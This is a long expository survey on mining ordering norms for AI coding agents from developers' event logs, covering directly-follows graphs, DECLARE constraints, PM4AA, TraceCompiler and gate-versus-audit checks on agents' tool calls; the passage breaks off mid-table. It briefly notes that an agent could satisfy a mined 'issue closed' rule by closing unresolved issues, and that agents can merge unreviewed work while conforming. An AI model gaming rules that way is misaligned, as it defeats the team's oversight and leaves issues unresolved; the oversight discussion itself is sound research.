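# Learning workflow norms for AI coding agents from developers' process logs

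## Event logs, ordering norms and process mining

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes for people to accept. Suppose every developer on a team posts a short plan under a bug report and waits for a colleague to agree before sending any code. An agent given a bug report finds the fault, fixes it, runs the tests and submits a working change without first posting a plan. It could not have learned about this step from the repository's documents, because nobody ever wrote it down. New developers learn it from colleagues, often after getting it wrong once.

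The step still left a record, because the team's tools stored the time of every plan, reply and code submission. Process mining, a family of techniques that extract regular sequences from timestamped records, could recover the pattern "reply, then code" from that data. The pattern may be an ordering norm, meaning an expectation, shared by the team, that one step comes before or after another, or it may just be how things have tended to go. If it is a norm, an agent ought to follow it, or at least somebody ought to notice when it doesn't.

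### What developers' tools record

Most teams keep their code in a version-control system such as Git. A commit is one saved set of edits, stored with its author, time and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared main version of the code. People discuss it, then merge or close it. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed change and approves it, asks for changes or objects. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds the software and runs its tests when somebody submits a change. An issue tracker holds bug reports and feature requests, each with a comment thread.

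Agents do fail to meet local requirements of this kind. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, start from the fact that an agent's change can pass functional tests without meeting a repository's contribution requirements. Their system looks for both explicit and implicit norms, and consults the Git history when needed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a manual review of 600 rejected agent pull requests, 38 of which had since disappeared. In 99 of them, automated builds or tests had failed. Others failed at a step outside the code, such as signing a contributor licence agreement. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports rates of 23.4% for style revisions and 27.1% for refactoring revisions to agents' work, and interprets them as a sign that general-purpose models miss local conventions. Those two figures are only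 weak evidence about the order of steps, because style concerns how the code looks.

If a project has published its rules, a developer can give them to the agent. The benchmark in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) puts the repository's contribution guidelines in a file in the agent's workspace and requires the agent to produce a commit and a written pull-request description. The team in the opening example has no such file, only its records.

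To mine those records, an analyst first turns them into an event log, a table with one row per recorded action. *Process Mining*, an overview by van der Aalst, lists the three columns that most tools need: a case, an activity name and a time. A case is the unit of work that events belong to, such as an issue or a pull request. A trace is the sequence of activity names in one case, sorted by time. Many cases can share the same trace, so for questions about order, an event log can be reduced to a list of distinct traces and the number of cases with each.

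In *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, Fahland (2022) calls extraction itself an act of modelling, since the analyst has to choose which features of the raw data describe which behaviour. In the opening example, using the issue as the case puts the plan, the reply and the code in one trace. Using the pull request instead leaves out the plan and the reply, because they happened before the pull request existed, so the team's unwritten step is missing from the data.

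Rubin, Günther and colleagues had to make such choices in *Process Mining Framework for Software Processes*, an early application to software. They treated five subprojects of ArgoUML, an open-source diagramming tool, as five cases, and about 400 commits as the events. A commit has no activity name, so they derived one from the path of each file. For example, a Java file in a source folder became "SRC", and a file in a test folder became "TESTS". They ignored commits that fitted no category.

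### Ten pull requests

A small invented log can show how the methods work. It covers ten pull requests that a team has merged, and it records four activities: opening the request, passing CI, review by a colleague, and merging.

| Trace | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| open, CI, review, merge | 6 |
| open, review, CI, merge | 2 |
| open, CI, merge | 1 |
| open, merge, CI | 1 |

Process discovery means building a model of a process from its event log. The simplest model, and the one that most commercial tools draw, is the directly-follows graph. Its nodes are the activities, plus an artificial start and end, and each arrow carries the number of times that one activity came immediately after another within the same case. As van der Aalst, in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, sets it out, the count for a pair (*a*, *b*) is

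#(*a*, *b*) = Σ L(σ) × (number of places in σ where *b* comes immediately after *a*),

where the sum runs over the different traces σ and L(σ) is the number of cases with that trace. For CI followed by merge, the two requests with an early review give 2 × 1 and the request without a review gives 1 × 1, so the arrow carries a 3. All ten cases start with "open". The other arrows are these:

| From \ to | CI | review | merge | end |
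|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CI | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| review | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| merge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

This graph is easy to misread. It has an arrow from open to merge and another from merge to the end, so it permits a pull request with no tests or review, which never happened. The two arrows come from different pull requests, and the graph keeps only pairs of neighbouring events. It also has a loop between CI and review, although no pull request went through either of them twice. Tests came before merging in nine cases out of ten, but the arrow from CI to merge has a count of only 3 because a review usually came in between.

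These faults grow with the data. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) uses a log from a simulated process with 10,000 cases, in each of which a confirmation eventually follows a request. After simplification, one commercial tool's graph showed 2,530 on the arrow from request to confirmation. A second tool drew a different graph from the same log.

Simplifying the graph means deleting arrows below some frequency, which can also mislead, as the ten pull requests show. Deleting every arrow with a count below 2 leaves a graph that still permits open, review, merge, with no tests. Deleting every arrow with a count below 6 leaves only open, CI, review, merge. This looks like a procedure, but it is the route the majority took, and it omits what happened in the two requests whose reviewers came in early. Richer notations such as Petri nets avoid some of this because they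 can show that two steps both happen, in either order.

### Single rules instead of whole maps

Norms rarely prescribe an entire process. "Somebody reviews the change before it goes in", for example, leaves everything else open. A declarative constraint is similarly limited to a single rule about order or occurrence, and is usually written in the language DECLARE. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) explain in *Declarative Process Specifications* that a set of constraints allows any sequence of steps that breaks none of them, whereas a process map allows only the sequences it contains.

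DECLARE supplies templates, and the user fills in the activities. Three of them carry most of the weight for ordering norms.

| Template | Meaning | Formula | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(*a*) | *a* happens at least once | F *a* | every case |
| Precedence(*a*, *b*) | *b* happens only if *a* has happened before it | G(*b* → O *a*) | *b* |
| Response(*a*, *b*) | if *a* happens, *b* happens at some point after it | G(*a* → F *b*) | *a* |

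The formulas are written in temporal logic, in which G means "at every point in the trace", F means "now or at some later point" and O means "at some earlier point". The event that triggers a rule is called its activation. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) explains this with precedence: an occurrence of *b* requires *a* to have occurred earlier, so *b* is the activation and *a* is the target. Precedence and response are easy to confuse in English. A request that a colleague reviews and then closes unmerged violates the response rule "every review leads to a merge" but not the precedence rule "review before merge".

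A trace formally satisfies a constraint if the constraint's trigger never occurs. The request that went open, CI, merge obeys "CI before review" only because it had no review. Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2025), in *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, therefore distinguish traces that violate a constraint, traces that satisfy it, and traces that satisfy it vacuously because the trigger never occurred.

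Discovery with constraints is then mostly counting. In the procedure that Di Ciccio and Montali describe, a program fills every template with every combination of distinct activities, measures how well each resulting rule holds, and removes rules that are redundant or fall below a threshold. Four activities give twelve ordered pairs, so there are twelve candidate precedence rules and twelve response rules. The usual measure is support, the share of cases in which a constraint holds. This definition is ambiguous for vacuous cases, and its different readings give the following results for the ten pull requests.

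| Rule | Cases that trigger it | Holds in | Share of triggering cases | Share of all cases, vacuous ones counted as satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI before merge | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Review before merge | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CI before review | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Every opened request is merged | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"CI before review" holds in 6 of the 8 cases that contain a review, or in 8 of 10 if the two cases without a review count as satisfied. Di Ciccio and Montali would call the first ratio, 0.75, the rule's confidence. Its support would be 0.6, because they leave vacuous cases out of the numerator but keep all cases in the denominator. They leave them out because a rule that was never triggered gives no information about the behaviour in the trace. Other work counts events instead of cases. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes*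 (2020) uses the share of triggering events that meet the rule, and *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) notes that process mining uses two definitions of support and confidence. The choice of unit matters for long cases, because counting by case records a single failure whether a pull request breaks a rule once in ten chances or at every chance.

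Orderings that meet a chosen threshold then become rules. At 0.5, "CI before merge", "review before merge" and "CI before review" all qualify with either way of counting. At 0.85, only "CI before merge" does. At 0.78, whether "CI before review" qualifies depends on how one treats the two pull requests that had no review. The log doesn't determine which threshold to use. In Di Ciccio and Montali's procedure, the thresholds default to zero and the user raises them. Their worked example, a university admissions process, uses 0.95.

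The perfect score in the bottom row of the table is suspect because the log holds only merged requests, so every opened request in it ends in a merge. If the team had also closed four requests without merging them, including those would lower the score to 10 of 14. It would also change the scores of the other rules. The four requests satisfy "review before merge" vacuously because they contain no merge. If an analyst counts such cases as satisfied, that rule's score rises from 8 of 10 to 12 of 14, or 0.857, which passes the 0.85 threshold even though the team reviewed the same number of merges as before.

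### Checking a trace against a rule

Conformance checking starts from a model or rule, compares a trace with it, and reports where they differ. Suppose an agent now works on the same team and produces the trace "open, CI, merge". A check against the rules mined at 0.5 reports one deviation, a merge with no earlier review. The rule "CI before review" doesn't apply because the trace contains no review. A check against the rules mined at 0.85 reports no deviations. One of the human developers did the same as the agent in the pull request that was merged after CI without a review.

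A gate is a check that can stop an action before it happens, while an audit examines recorded behaviour and reports deviations without stopping them. Precedence rules suit gates because they are violated at a definite moment. Once a merge has gone through without a review, no later review can repair the trace, so the gate belongs at the merge. Response rules have no such moment while a case is still running, because the awaited step may still happen. Di Ciccio and Montali therefore distinguish between temporarily and permanently violated rules.

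The meaning of a deviation depends on where the model came from. Van der Aalst observes in the overview of the field that hand-drawn models are often normative, so a departure from one is undesired behaviour, while models discovered by a program are descriptive, so a departure is an outlier. Rubin and colleagues' study of ArgoUML includes both kinds of deviation. In the model they discovered, developers started with web pages, readme files or build files, then moved on to source code and then to tests. The conformance check showed that the team working on C++ support had made no readme file, which may be only a difference from the other subprojects. The researchers also checked the software engineering principle that whoever writes the code should not write its tests, and found one developer doing both for C++. This principle did not come from the log, and its breach is the only one of the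 two deviations that they call a violation.

A mined norm is an ordering of events that someone extracts from logs and then treats as a rule. This turns a descriptive model into a normative one without any change in the data, so it needs a justification beyond how often the ordering appears in the logs.

### Norms, habits and enforced orders

"CI before review", which holds in 6 cases out of 8, could be an ordering norm or a habit, and the log of ten pull requests would be the same either way. Reviewers on this team may refuse to read a change until its tests have passed, and send it back if the author asks too soon. In that case the order is a norm, and the refusal is a sanction, which is a reaction that marks an act as wrong, such as a rejected patch, a revert or a reviewer's objection. Or the tests may come first only because they take four minutes and a colleague doesn't get round to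 reading the change until after lunch, and nobody would mind a different order. That would make it a habit, an order that is common in practice whether or not anyone expects it.

Software can also impose an order. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* describes settings that block a pull request until it has passed its checks or collected a given number of approvals. In a repository with such a setting, "CI before merge" should hold in practically every case, but its support reflects the setting. Somebody presumably had a reason for switching it on, but the log cannot show whether anyone still cares about that reason. Even full support doesn't guarantee that the tests ran, because a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" also lets the change through, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. An agent doesn't need a mined norm to follow an order like this, because the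 software will block it as it would anyone else.

Frequency can also understate how strict a norm is. In the example, "review before merge" scores lower than "CI before merge", yet it may be the stricter norm. If both unreviewed merges were emergency repairs, and a colleague complained about each the next morning, these exceptions would be the best evidence the team has produced for the rule. But a log that records only four activities would not include the complaints. It is harder to determine whether any log could distinguish an obligation from a frequent order. Real logs also lose and misplace steps, unlike the invented log in the example.

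*Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model turns an expert's description of a process into constraints, the program computes each constraint's support and confidence from the log, and the expert chooses which rules to keep. For coding agents, there are three positions on how much of that choice a team can base on the log alone. The first would give agents the mined step orders as instructions or enforce them with gates. The second would use mined norms only for auditing, so that a person reviews unusual traces but frequency alone never stops the agent. The third would rely on rules that people write or confirm, and would use logs only to find candidates.

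## The case for specifying agents from mined workflows

Few teams set aside time to write down how they work, and the oldest argument for mining a workflow is that it saves most of that effort. Cook and Wolf made this argument about human developers in 1995, in *Automating Process Discovery through Event-Data Analysis*. Tools of that period could automate or analyse a development process only if somebody first supplied a formal model of it, and such models were hard to build, expensive and easy to get wrong. The projects with the most problems stood to gain the most from the tools, but their managers were the least willing to invest in new methods. Cook and Wolf proposed computing a first model from event data, a method they called process discovery. They reasoned that every project has some process to discover, "whether good or bad".

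They had to assume that a project's developers were willing to collect the data. Version control and issue trackers now collect it as a side effect of ordinary work, so any project that is a few years old already has a log.

### From event sequences to a state machine

*Discovering Models of Software Processes from Event-Based Data* (Cook and Wolf, 1996) introduces the Markov method, one of its discovery methods, and explains it with an invented stream of 38 events in which people edit a design document, review it and check it in (save it to the shared store). Two routines recur in the stream. Both start with an edit, but the review comes before the check-in in one and after it in the other. The method should produce a finite state machine that captures both routines. A finite state machine is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the event that moves the process from one state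 to the next.

The program begins by counting. One table holds the probability of each event given the event before it, and another holds the probability given the two events before it. Without the pairs that never occur, the second table looks like this:

| Last two events | Next: edit | Next: review | Next: check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit, review | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| edit, check-in | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
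| review, check-in | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| check-in, review | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| review, edit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| check-in, edit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Next, the program draws a graph with one node for each type of event, and adds arrows for every sequence that meets the user's minimum probability and minimum number of occurrences. For example, "review, edit, check-in" occurs three times and has a probability of 0.50. If thethresholds are below those values, the program adds an arrow from review to edit and another from edit to check-in.

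At this stage the graph has the same fault as the directly-follows graph of the ten pull requests. It has arrows from edit to check-in and from check-in to edit, so it allows the sequence edit, check-in, edit without a review, although this sequence never occurred. The program looks up the sequence in the table, finds a probability of zero, and splits the check-in node into two, one that follows an edit and one that precedes an edit. If the end of a case counted as an event, the same repair would remove the earlier graph's path from open straight to merge and then to the end.

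The last step turns every arrow into a state and every event into an arrow between states. Merging redundant states then leaves a machine with two loops, one for each routine. With both thresholds at zero, the machine accepts every sequence in the data.

That guarantee covers only the machine's fit to the event stream, not what the team expects. In the example stream, check-in directly follows seven of the twelve edits and review follows the other five, so the machine allows both. An agent that followed this machine could check in unreviewed work and still conform.

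### Why an engineer had to finish the model

Cook and Wolf treated the machine as a draft. They wanted a process engineer who already knew the project to choose the thresholds, interpret the states and edit the result. One reason is that a log contains only sequences that occurred, with none marked as forbidden. They cite a proof by Gold that no algorithm can find the smallest correct machine from such positive examples alone, because it can't tell when it has generalised too far. Another reason is that the log covers only part of the work, since most staff meetings leave no event in it. They chose state machines because these are convenient for describing past behaviour, but thought richer notations were arguably better for prescribing a process.

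The researchers tried the method at AT&T Bell Laboratories, on a telecommunications group's process for handling customers' problem reports. The group had documented this process but did not strictly enforce it. The data covered 159 reports, with about 32 events each. A model based on the documents accounted for about 40% of the recorded behaviour. At low thresholds the Markov method produced a machine with 47 states, which was too detailed, and at high thresholds it produced disconnected fragments with 41 states in all. The researchers then merged, deleted and changed states by hand to get a 27-state model that accounted for about 65% of the behaviour.

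In the same study, customers rejected the fix in 18 of the 159 cases, and those cases deviated more from the discovered model. They averaged 60.0 on one aggregate measure of deviation, compared with 24.5 for the cases with accepted fixes. Cook and Wolf therefore suspected that the deviations were inappropriate. If following the usual process is associated with better fixes, it seems sensible to specify that process for an agent.

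The evidence for this is thin, though. The two groups did not differ significantly on six other measures. Since 141 of the 159 cases ended well, the frequent patterns came mostly from successful cases to begin with. And a difficult fault could cause both the detours and the rejection.

### The alternative of generic roles

A coding agent without a mined process still follows whatever process its training and its developer's instructions produce. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks in which several agents cooperate, the designers fixed roles such as product manager, programmer and tester in advance. Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, object that such roles ignore how a particular project works. A safety-critical system may need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification,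 which would be pointless for a small utility. An agent with a very broad role is also hard to build and test, while many agents with very narrow roles spend their effort on coordination. Bala and colleagues want to use the project's own history to decide which roles it needs and how broad they should be.

DAPLab's *pal agents*, a research proposal from Columbia University, argues that adopting an agent that cannot adapt forces people to change workflows they have refined over years. The proposed agents would follow a workflow graph mined from commit histories, document versions and chat logs, and ask questions along the way.

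*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation, in which a program executes fixed steps, from "framed" autonomy, in which an agent chooses its own actions within the limits of an organisation's process. This distinction offers an answer to the worry that a mined workflow would make agents rigid. The manifesto, whose signatories include three of the four people behind the system described next, leaves open how an organisation builds the frame. Declarative constraints are an obvious candidate because they leave many choices to the agent.

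Research on automatic bug fixing also offers some support. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of that field, concludes that a repository's history can make implicit design expectations more visible to agents. Lingxi, a system it covers, abstracts design patterns and coding practices from past pairs of issues and fixes. This is only indirect evidence for mined workflows, since it concerns what the code should look like, not the order in which people work.

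The case for specifying agents from mined workflows is most persuasive when the log is compared with the alternative. Nobody has written down the project's process or is about to. Without the log, the agent would start with generic assumptions, whereas the log is at least evidence about this project.

### How PM4AA builds agents from a repository

Bala and colleagues built a working pipeline based on this argument, called PM4AA (Process Mining for Agentic AI). It first downloads a repository's history from GitHub as an object-centric event log, which links each event to every object it involves instead of to a single case. A review can belong to an issue, a pull request and several people at once, and analysts can choose the case later. However, the download tool does not parse pull requests, so in practice the objects are issues, commits and user accounts.

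In the second step, PM4AA labels each commit using its message, whereas Rubin and colleagues named commits after the files they changed. Many projects follow Conventional Commits, a standard in which each message starts with a type, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a repair or "docs" for documentation. The program extracts the type and assigns the commit to one of ten task classes.

Then a fixed sequence of rules gives every account exactly one role. Automated accounts become bots, and people who have never committed anything become issue reporters. Anyone with at least 20 commits in three or more classes of task becomes a maintainer. The remaining people become quality engineers, technical writers, feature developers or DevOps engineers (who look after builds and deployment), depending on which class makes up the largest share of their work. Anyone who fits none of these roles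 becomes a general contributor. Bala and colleagues call the cut-offs pragmatic heuristics. In the fourth step, PM4AA splits the log by role, and each role's log keeps every event involving someone with that role.

The fifth step is the mining. The program deletes activities and arrows whose frequency is below about 2% of the role's event count, then uses an object-centric directly-follows graph to set the scope of each agent's tasks. A second algorithm draws a flow chart. To find rules, the program converts the log back into an ordinary one with the issue as the case and keeps the DECLARE constraints with support of at least 0.5, so a rule can qualify even if nearly half of the issues break it. A language model also writes a prose description of each role from that role's frequencies.

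Finally, BOB, an IBM system that draws on several language models, receives all this material and a prompt to design an application for handling issues. It writes the application using LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. According to Bala and colleagues, the mined constraints supply policy checks and approval gates. PM4AA is designed to treat a frequent pattern as a norm, without having a person confirm the constraint or testing it against other evidence in the repository.

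### The Commitizen case

The test project was Commitizen, an open-source tool that helps developers write commit messages in a standard format. Its log covers eight years, from November 2017 to November 2025, and contains 21,488 events and 589 accounts. The program could parse 62.2% of the 2,765 commit messages, and the other commits got no task label, although few projects ought to suit this step better. The accounts and events were spread very unevenly over the roles:

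| Role | Accounts | Events | Informative constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reporter | 425 | 16,037 | yes |
| Contributor | 66 | 236 | no |
| Quality engineer | 37 | 194 | no |
| Technical writer | 23 | 71 | no |
| Feature developer | 20 | 100 | no |
| Maintainer | 8 | 2,149 | no |
| Bot | 6 | 3,394 | yes |
| DevOps engineer | 4 | 15 | no |

The finished application had five agents, because a single implementation agent took over the work of feature developers, contributors, maintainers and DevOps engineers. Bala and colleagues ran three smoke tests, which are quick checks that a program works at all. The application sent a request for a fuller readme file to the technical writer agent, a request for a "hello world" function to the implementation agent, and a report of a file upload crash to the bot agent, which planned to label the issue and assign a maintainer. The researchers present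 these tests as sanity checks, not as evidence of general effectiveness. None of the tests checked whether an agent followed a sequence of steps that Commitizen's developers use.

They also asked ten people to rate the specifications of four roles on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The participants were master's students, doctoral students and teaching assistants from one university. They read the specifications but never used the running agents.

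| Statement about the specification | Median |
|---|---|
| It is clear what input the agent needs | 4 |
| The agent's tasks and responsibilities are clear | 4 |
| Coordinating with the agent would take little effort | 4 |
| I could isolate and debug the agent's mistakes | 3 |
| It is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must wait | 2 |

The 4 for coordination is hard to interpret because the paper describes that statement as negatively framed but prints it in a positive form. The most revealing score is the 2 in the bottom row, which was 1.5 for the technical writer. Bala and colleagues suggest that readers could not tell whether this agent would publish its changes or only draft them for approval. "Wait for a colleague before you act" is an ordering norm, like the unwritten step that the agent missed in the opening example, so the specifications were weakest on what mined norms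 are supposed to make clear.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, give a reason to expect such a gap. They argue that a discovered model can describe the past but does not by itself justify an action. They want any system that acts on mined evidence to state separately which person or organisation authorised the action, and to be able to defer, ask or refuse. A log may show that a maintainer merged a change but not whether anyone else was allowed to.

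### What the mining recovered

As the last column of the roles table shows, people in six of the eight roles performed only one type of activity. This explains much of the problem, because an ordering rule needs at least two types. The log therefore yielded ordering rules only for bots and for people who have never committed code, and none for the people who write, test and document the software.

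Even for the issue reporter, the paper prints only one constraint, Existence(closed), which requires somebody to close an issue at least once. It doesn't specify an order of steps, and it was obvious without eight years of data that issues tend to get closed. As an instruction it could do harm, since an agent can satisfy it by closing unresolved issues. The finished specification tells the agent not to close issues without strong evidence that they are resolved. That is good advice, but it cannot have come from the printed constraint. It more likely came from material about issue trackers in language models' training data.

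The closest thing to a workflow norm is in the prose description of the issue reporter, which lists "reviewed, merged, closed" as a typical path. Reviews and merges are odd entries in the log of people who have never committed anything, especially when eight maintainers with 2,149 events show only one type of activity. The log may store one person's commits and issue activity under separate accounts, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

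The split by role may also hide norms. In "review before merge", the author of a change and its reviewer often have different roles, so the norm's steps can end up in separate logs. Other methods keep these steps together, such as the algorithm in *Agent Miner* (Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2022), which models the participants in a process along with their interactions. On industrial data, its models were often more faithful than those from conventional discovery. Bala and colleagues set such work aside as retrospective because it aims to simulate processes, not deploy agents. But the hand-overs between people are probably the part most worth mining for ordering norms.

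The roles are less specific to the project than one would expect from the argument for PM4AA. They come from a predefined vocabulary, and the log only determines who has which role. When Bala and colleagues explain why their study had no comparison group, they note that generic roles would have overlapped significantly with the generated ones. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much the log contributed to the good scores for clear tasks, since a language model that has never seen Commitizen could presumably write a clear job description for a technical writer.

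None of this refutes the idea of specifying agents from mined workflows. Commitizen's log was a poor source of ordering norms after the pipeline divided it up, but a log that kept each change together with its reviews and test runs could yield rules like those from the ten pull requests. Bala and colleagues plan to add CI logs and to let people hold several roles. So far, their case shows that a pipeline can produce running agents from a repository, but it does not show whether those agents would follow the project's norms.

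### Workflows from agents' own traces

Agents' own traces record their work in much finer steps than repository events do. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) mines such traces by grouping an agent's past attempts at the same task, removing retries and dead ends, and compiling what remains into a workflow that runs mostly without a language model. It fixes the order of two calls only when the later one uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one, such as an access token from a login, since an agent may have made two independent calls one after the other by chance.

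El Yadouni and Li compared this rule with simpler ones on 15,775 known dependencies in computer-generated travel dialogues. When they treated every pair of consecutive calls as a dependency, 58.4% of the resulting links were correct. Keeping only the frequent pairs raised this to 61.7%. A mechanical version of their rule reached 92.8% and found 94.3% of the dependencies. It had an advantage because it used information about which calls shared a value, which the simpler rules lacked, and most of its accuracy came from picking the most recent candidate. Still, mining workflows from frequent orderings is risky, because nearly two in five of the frequent pairs were not dependencies.

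In a second experiment, the system compiled three traces of an agent requesting money through a simulated payment service into a workflow, reducing 34 calls to 11. To test the workflow, the researchers held out each trace in turn and allowed only the ways of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one trace, in which the recipient was missing from the address book used in the other two, and the workflow stopped without requesting any money. For another task, the traces did not show whether the agent should add songs to a playlist or remove them, so the system produced no workflow. By contrast, PM4AA skipped constraint mining for roles with too little variety but still generated agents for them.

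*FlowScout* (2026) describes a similar system that relies less on the mined order. The system mines a process model from validated records of tool use, optimises it as a first draft of the workflow, and uses separate tasks to choose the best version. This works because each version either solves the tasks or doesn't. Compliance with a norm seems harder to score, since an agent's code can pass every test even if the agent skipped the discussion that the team expected.

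El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that traces from a single agent may reflect that agent's habits rather than the structure of the task. Their dependency rule removes some of those habits, but it would also remove many of a team's norms. For example, a merge uses no value that a review produces, so the system might keep the review as a step that policy requires but would have no grounds for placing it before the merge.

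## The case for using mined norms to audit agents

A mined rule that is too unreliable to give an agent as an instruction can still help someone check the agent's work afterwards. Suppose a team has mined the rule "review before merge" from its log. If the website goes down at two in the morning, when no reviewer is awake, an agent that must obey the rule will leave its repair unmerged. If the team uses the rule only for audits, the agent merges the repair, and the next day a developer gets an alert, sees that the merge ended the outage, and closes the alert. The rule is wrong for this emergency in both cases, but in the audit the mistake takes only a few minutes of a developer's time.

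An audit can therefore use norms that would be unsuitable for a specification. When an agent departs from usual practice, a person reviews the departure and judges whether the agent did anything wrong. Nobody has to decide in advance whether an order of steps is a norm or a habit, because people's responses to the alerts help to answer that. If colleagues dismiss every alert, the order was probably a habit. The agent can also follow a better order than the one in the log.

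Cook and Wolf (1999) made a similar argument about human developers. Their later methods measure how far a recorded process departs from a model, because they thought a yes or no gives too little information about work with so many exceptions. A measure of degree allows for departures that are unavoidable and even necessary. It also lets an auditor start with the largest departures, some of which may show that the process itself should change.

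An audit comes too late to prevent a harmful action. A team can usually revert a bad merge the next morning, but it may not be able to recover customer data that an agent has deleted. The case for audits is therefore strongest for reversible actions.

### Checking developers against written rules

Researchers at the University of Maryland tried this kind of audit on people long before coding agents existed. In their method, a manager and an analyst write down the intended process and the patterns that would indicate a violation. A program searches the version-control history for those patterns. The analyst then reads the code or interviews developers to find out why each violation happened, and the team corrects the rule, the process or its own behaviour.

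In *Are Developers Complying with the Process*, Zazworka, Stapel and colleagues applied the method in 2010 to a five-day course in extreme programming (XP), a style of development with strict working practices. Fourteen students in Hannover built Java software in two teams, while analysts in Maryland checked each day's data overnight. The students answered an anonymous questionnaire at the end.

| Practice | What counted as a violation | Violations found | What the students said |
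|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test first | A class enters the repository before its test | 24 of 47 new classes | 10 of 14 did it "sometimes" or "never" |
| Switch partners | The same pair works on two consecutive tasks | 9 in one team, 5 in the other | 1 of 14 always switched as required |
| Keep restructuring the code | No restructuring at all, or only in one stage | None | 3 of 14 never did it |

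Some of the first alerts were false. The original test rule required a test for every Java file, including interfaces, which have nothing to test because they only declare functions. The analysts noticed this when they looked at the violations and excluded interfaces from the next version of the rule, but they don't report how many false alarms there were. Most of the remaining violations were probably real, since the students admitted to them. The students said they had not written tests first because new features for the customer had a higher priority.

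The alerts also seem to have changed behaviour. In the first two iterations, one team wrote the test first for only 4 of 18 new classes. After the course leaders discussed the violations with the students, that team did so for 5 of the next 8. These numbers are small, and the study found no link between conformance and product quality.

The researchers had no written standard for how much restructuring is enough. They suggested using the observed rates, 19% and 24% of commits, as thresholds in a later study, which would make the rates mined norms. Zazworka and colleagues say that deriving a process from its execution in this way works only if people performed the process appropriately during data collection.

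*Tool Supported Detection and Judgment of Nonconformance in Process Execution*, by Zazworka, Basili and Shull, describes a harder test, an aerospace project in which seven programmers had spent two years on a system of nearly 2,000 Java classes. After the project ended, the analysts compared its repository with two planned processes. One was a schedule of start and finish dates for work on each class. Halfway through the first phase, 96 planned classes were overdue, another 33 were slightly late and 153 had appeared too early. Another 441 classes in the repository were not in the plan.

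The analysts guessed that the team was falling behind and had imported outside libraries. A project participant explained instead that the programmers had split many large classes into smaller ones and nobody had updated the plan, so the large classes looked overdue and the small ones looked unplanned. The alerts correctly showed that the plan no longer described the project. They could not show whether the work was late, although that phase did end two weeks behind schedule.

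The other process required unit testing and code review for every class, and changing a class after both steps counted as a violation. On 8 October, 24 classes had such changes. The analysts read the changes to eight of them, chosen at random, and found that five altered what the program did. The other three involved only documentation or rewritten code that behaved as before, so those alerts were false alarms by the analysts' own standard of risk.

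*Process Conformance Testing* (2010), a thesis on the same method, covers four studies of eight processes in classrooms and professional settings. Developers violated all eight, sometimes for good reason. For example, they broke the rule on switching partners because it required switching too often. Checking added 3.4% overhead in the professional setting and 12.1% in the classroom.

Serebrenik, Poncin and van den Brand checked whether students at Eindhoven University of Technology followed the European Space Agency's software guidelines, which require developers to build the final product from scratch instead of reusing the prototype. The researchers' tool merged records from sources such as version control, issue trackers and mail archives into one log, and a second program plotted each file's history. The plot showed two triangles of growing file activity, one for the prototype and one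 for the product, if a team had started from scratch, but only one triangle if it had kept its prototype. One of six groups had reused its prototype, and three of the six had violations serious enough that the teacher should have considered stepping in. *Mining Student Capstone Projects with FRASR and ProM* (2011) recommends such mining as a supplement to existing ways of assessing students, such as peer evaluation.

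In all of these studies, people wrote the rules and used logs only to check whether they were followed. The studies are good evidence that version-control data can reveal departures from a process and that somebody has to investigate before drawing conclusions, but not that mined rules would work as well. Even the human-written rules needed correcting after the first alerts, and mined rules would presumably need more correction.

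### Gates and audits for tool calls

A coding agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as "read this file" or "merge this branch". Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, introduce a language for writing temporal rules about these calls. It extends the kind of logic behind DECLARE, so a rule can also refer to a call's arguments and results. For example, it can require that every file an agent opens is eventually closed. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a finished trace is

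C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

A trace that breaks no rule scores 1, and one that breaks every rule scores 0. The logic does not determine the weights, so Elkoussy and Perez chose them. They give 4 to a rule about the whole sequence, 3 to a rule about the order of two calls, and 1 to a rule about exact arguments, so that one arithmetic slip does not lower the score much.

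The same rules can be used in an audit, which scores the finished trace, or in a gate, which checks each proposed call before it runs. The gate blocks a call if adding it to the trace would create a bad prefix, meaning a beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the rule. For a precedence rule such as "A before B", the gate can block a B that comes before any A. A response rule such as "A is eventually followed by B" has no bad prefixes because B may still come. Only an audit can check such a rule, unless the team adds a deadline such as "within five steps".

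The trace open, CI, merge from the ten-pull-request example shows the difference:

| Trace so far | CI before merge | Review before merge | Every opened request is merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | undecided | undecided | undecided |
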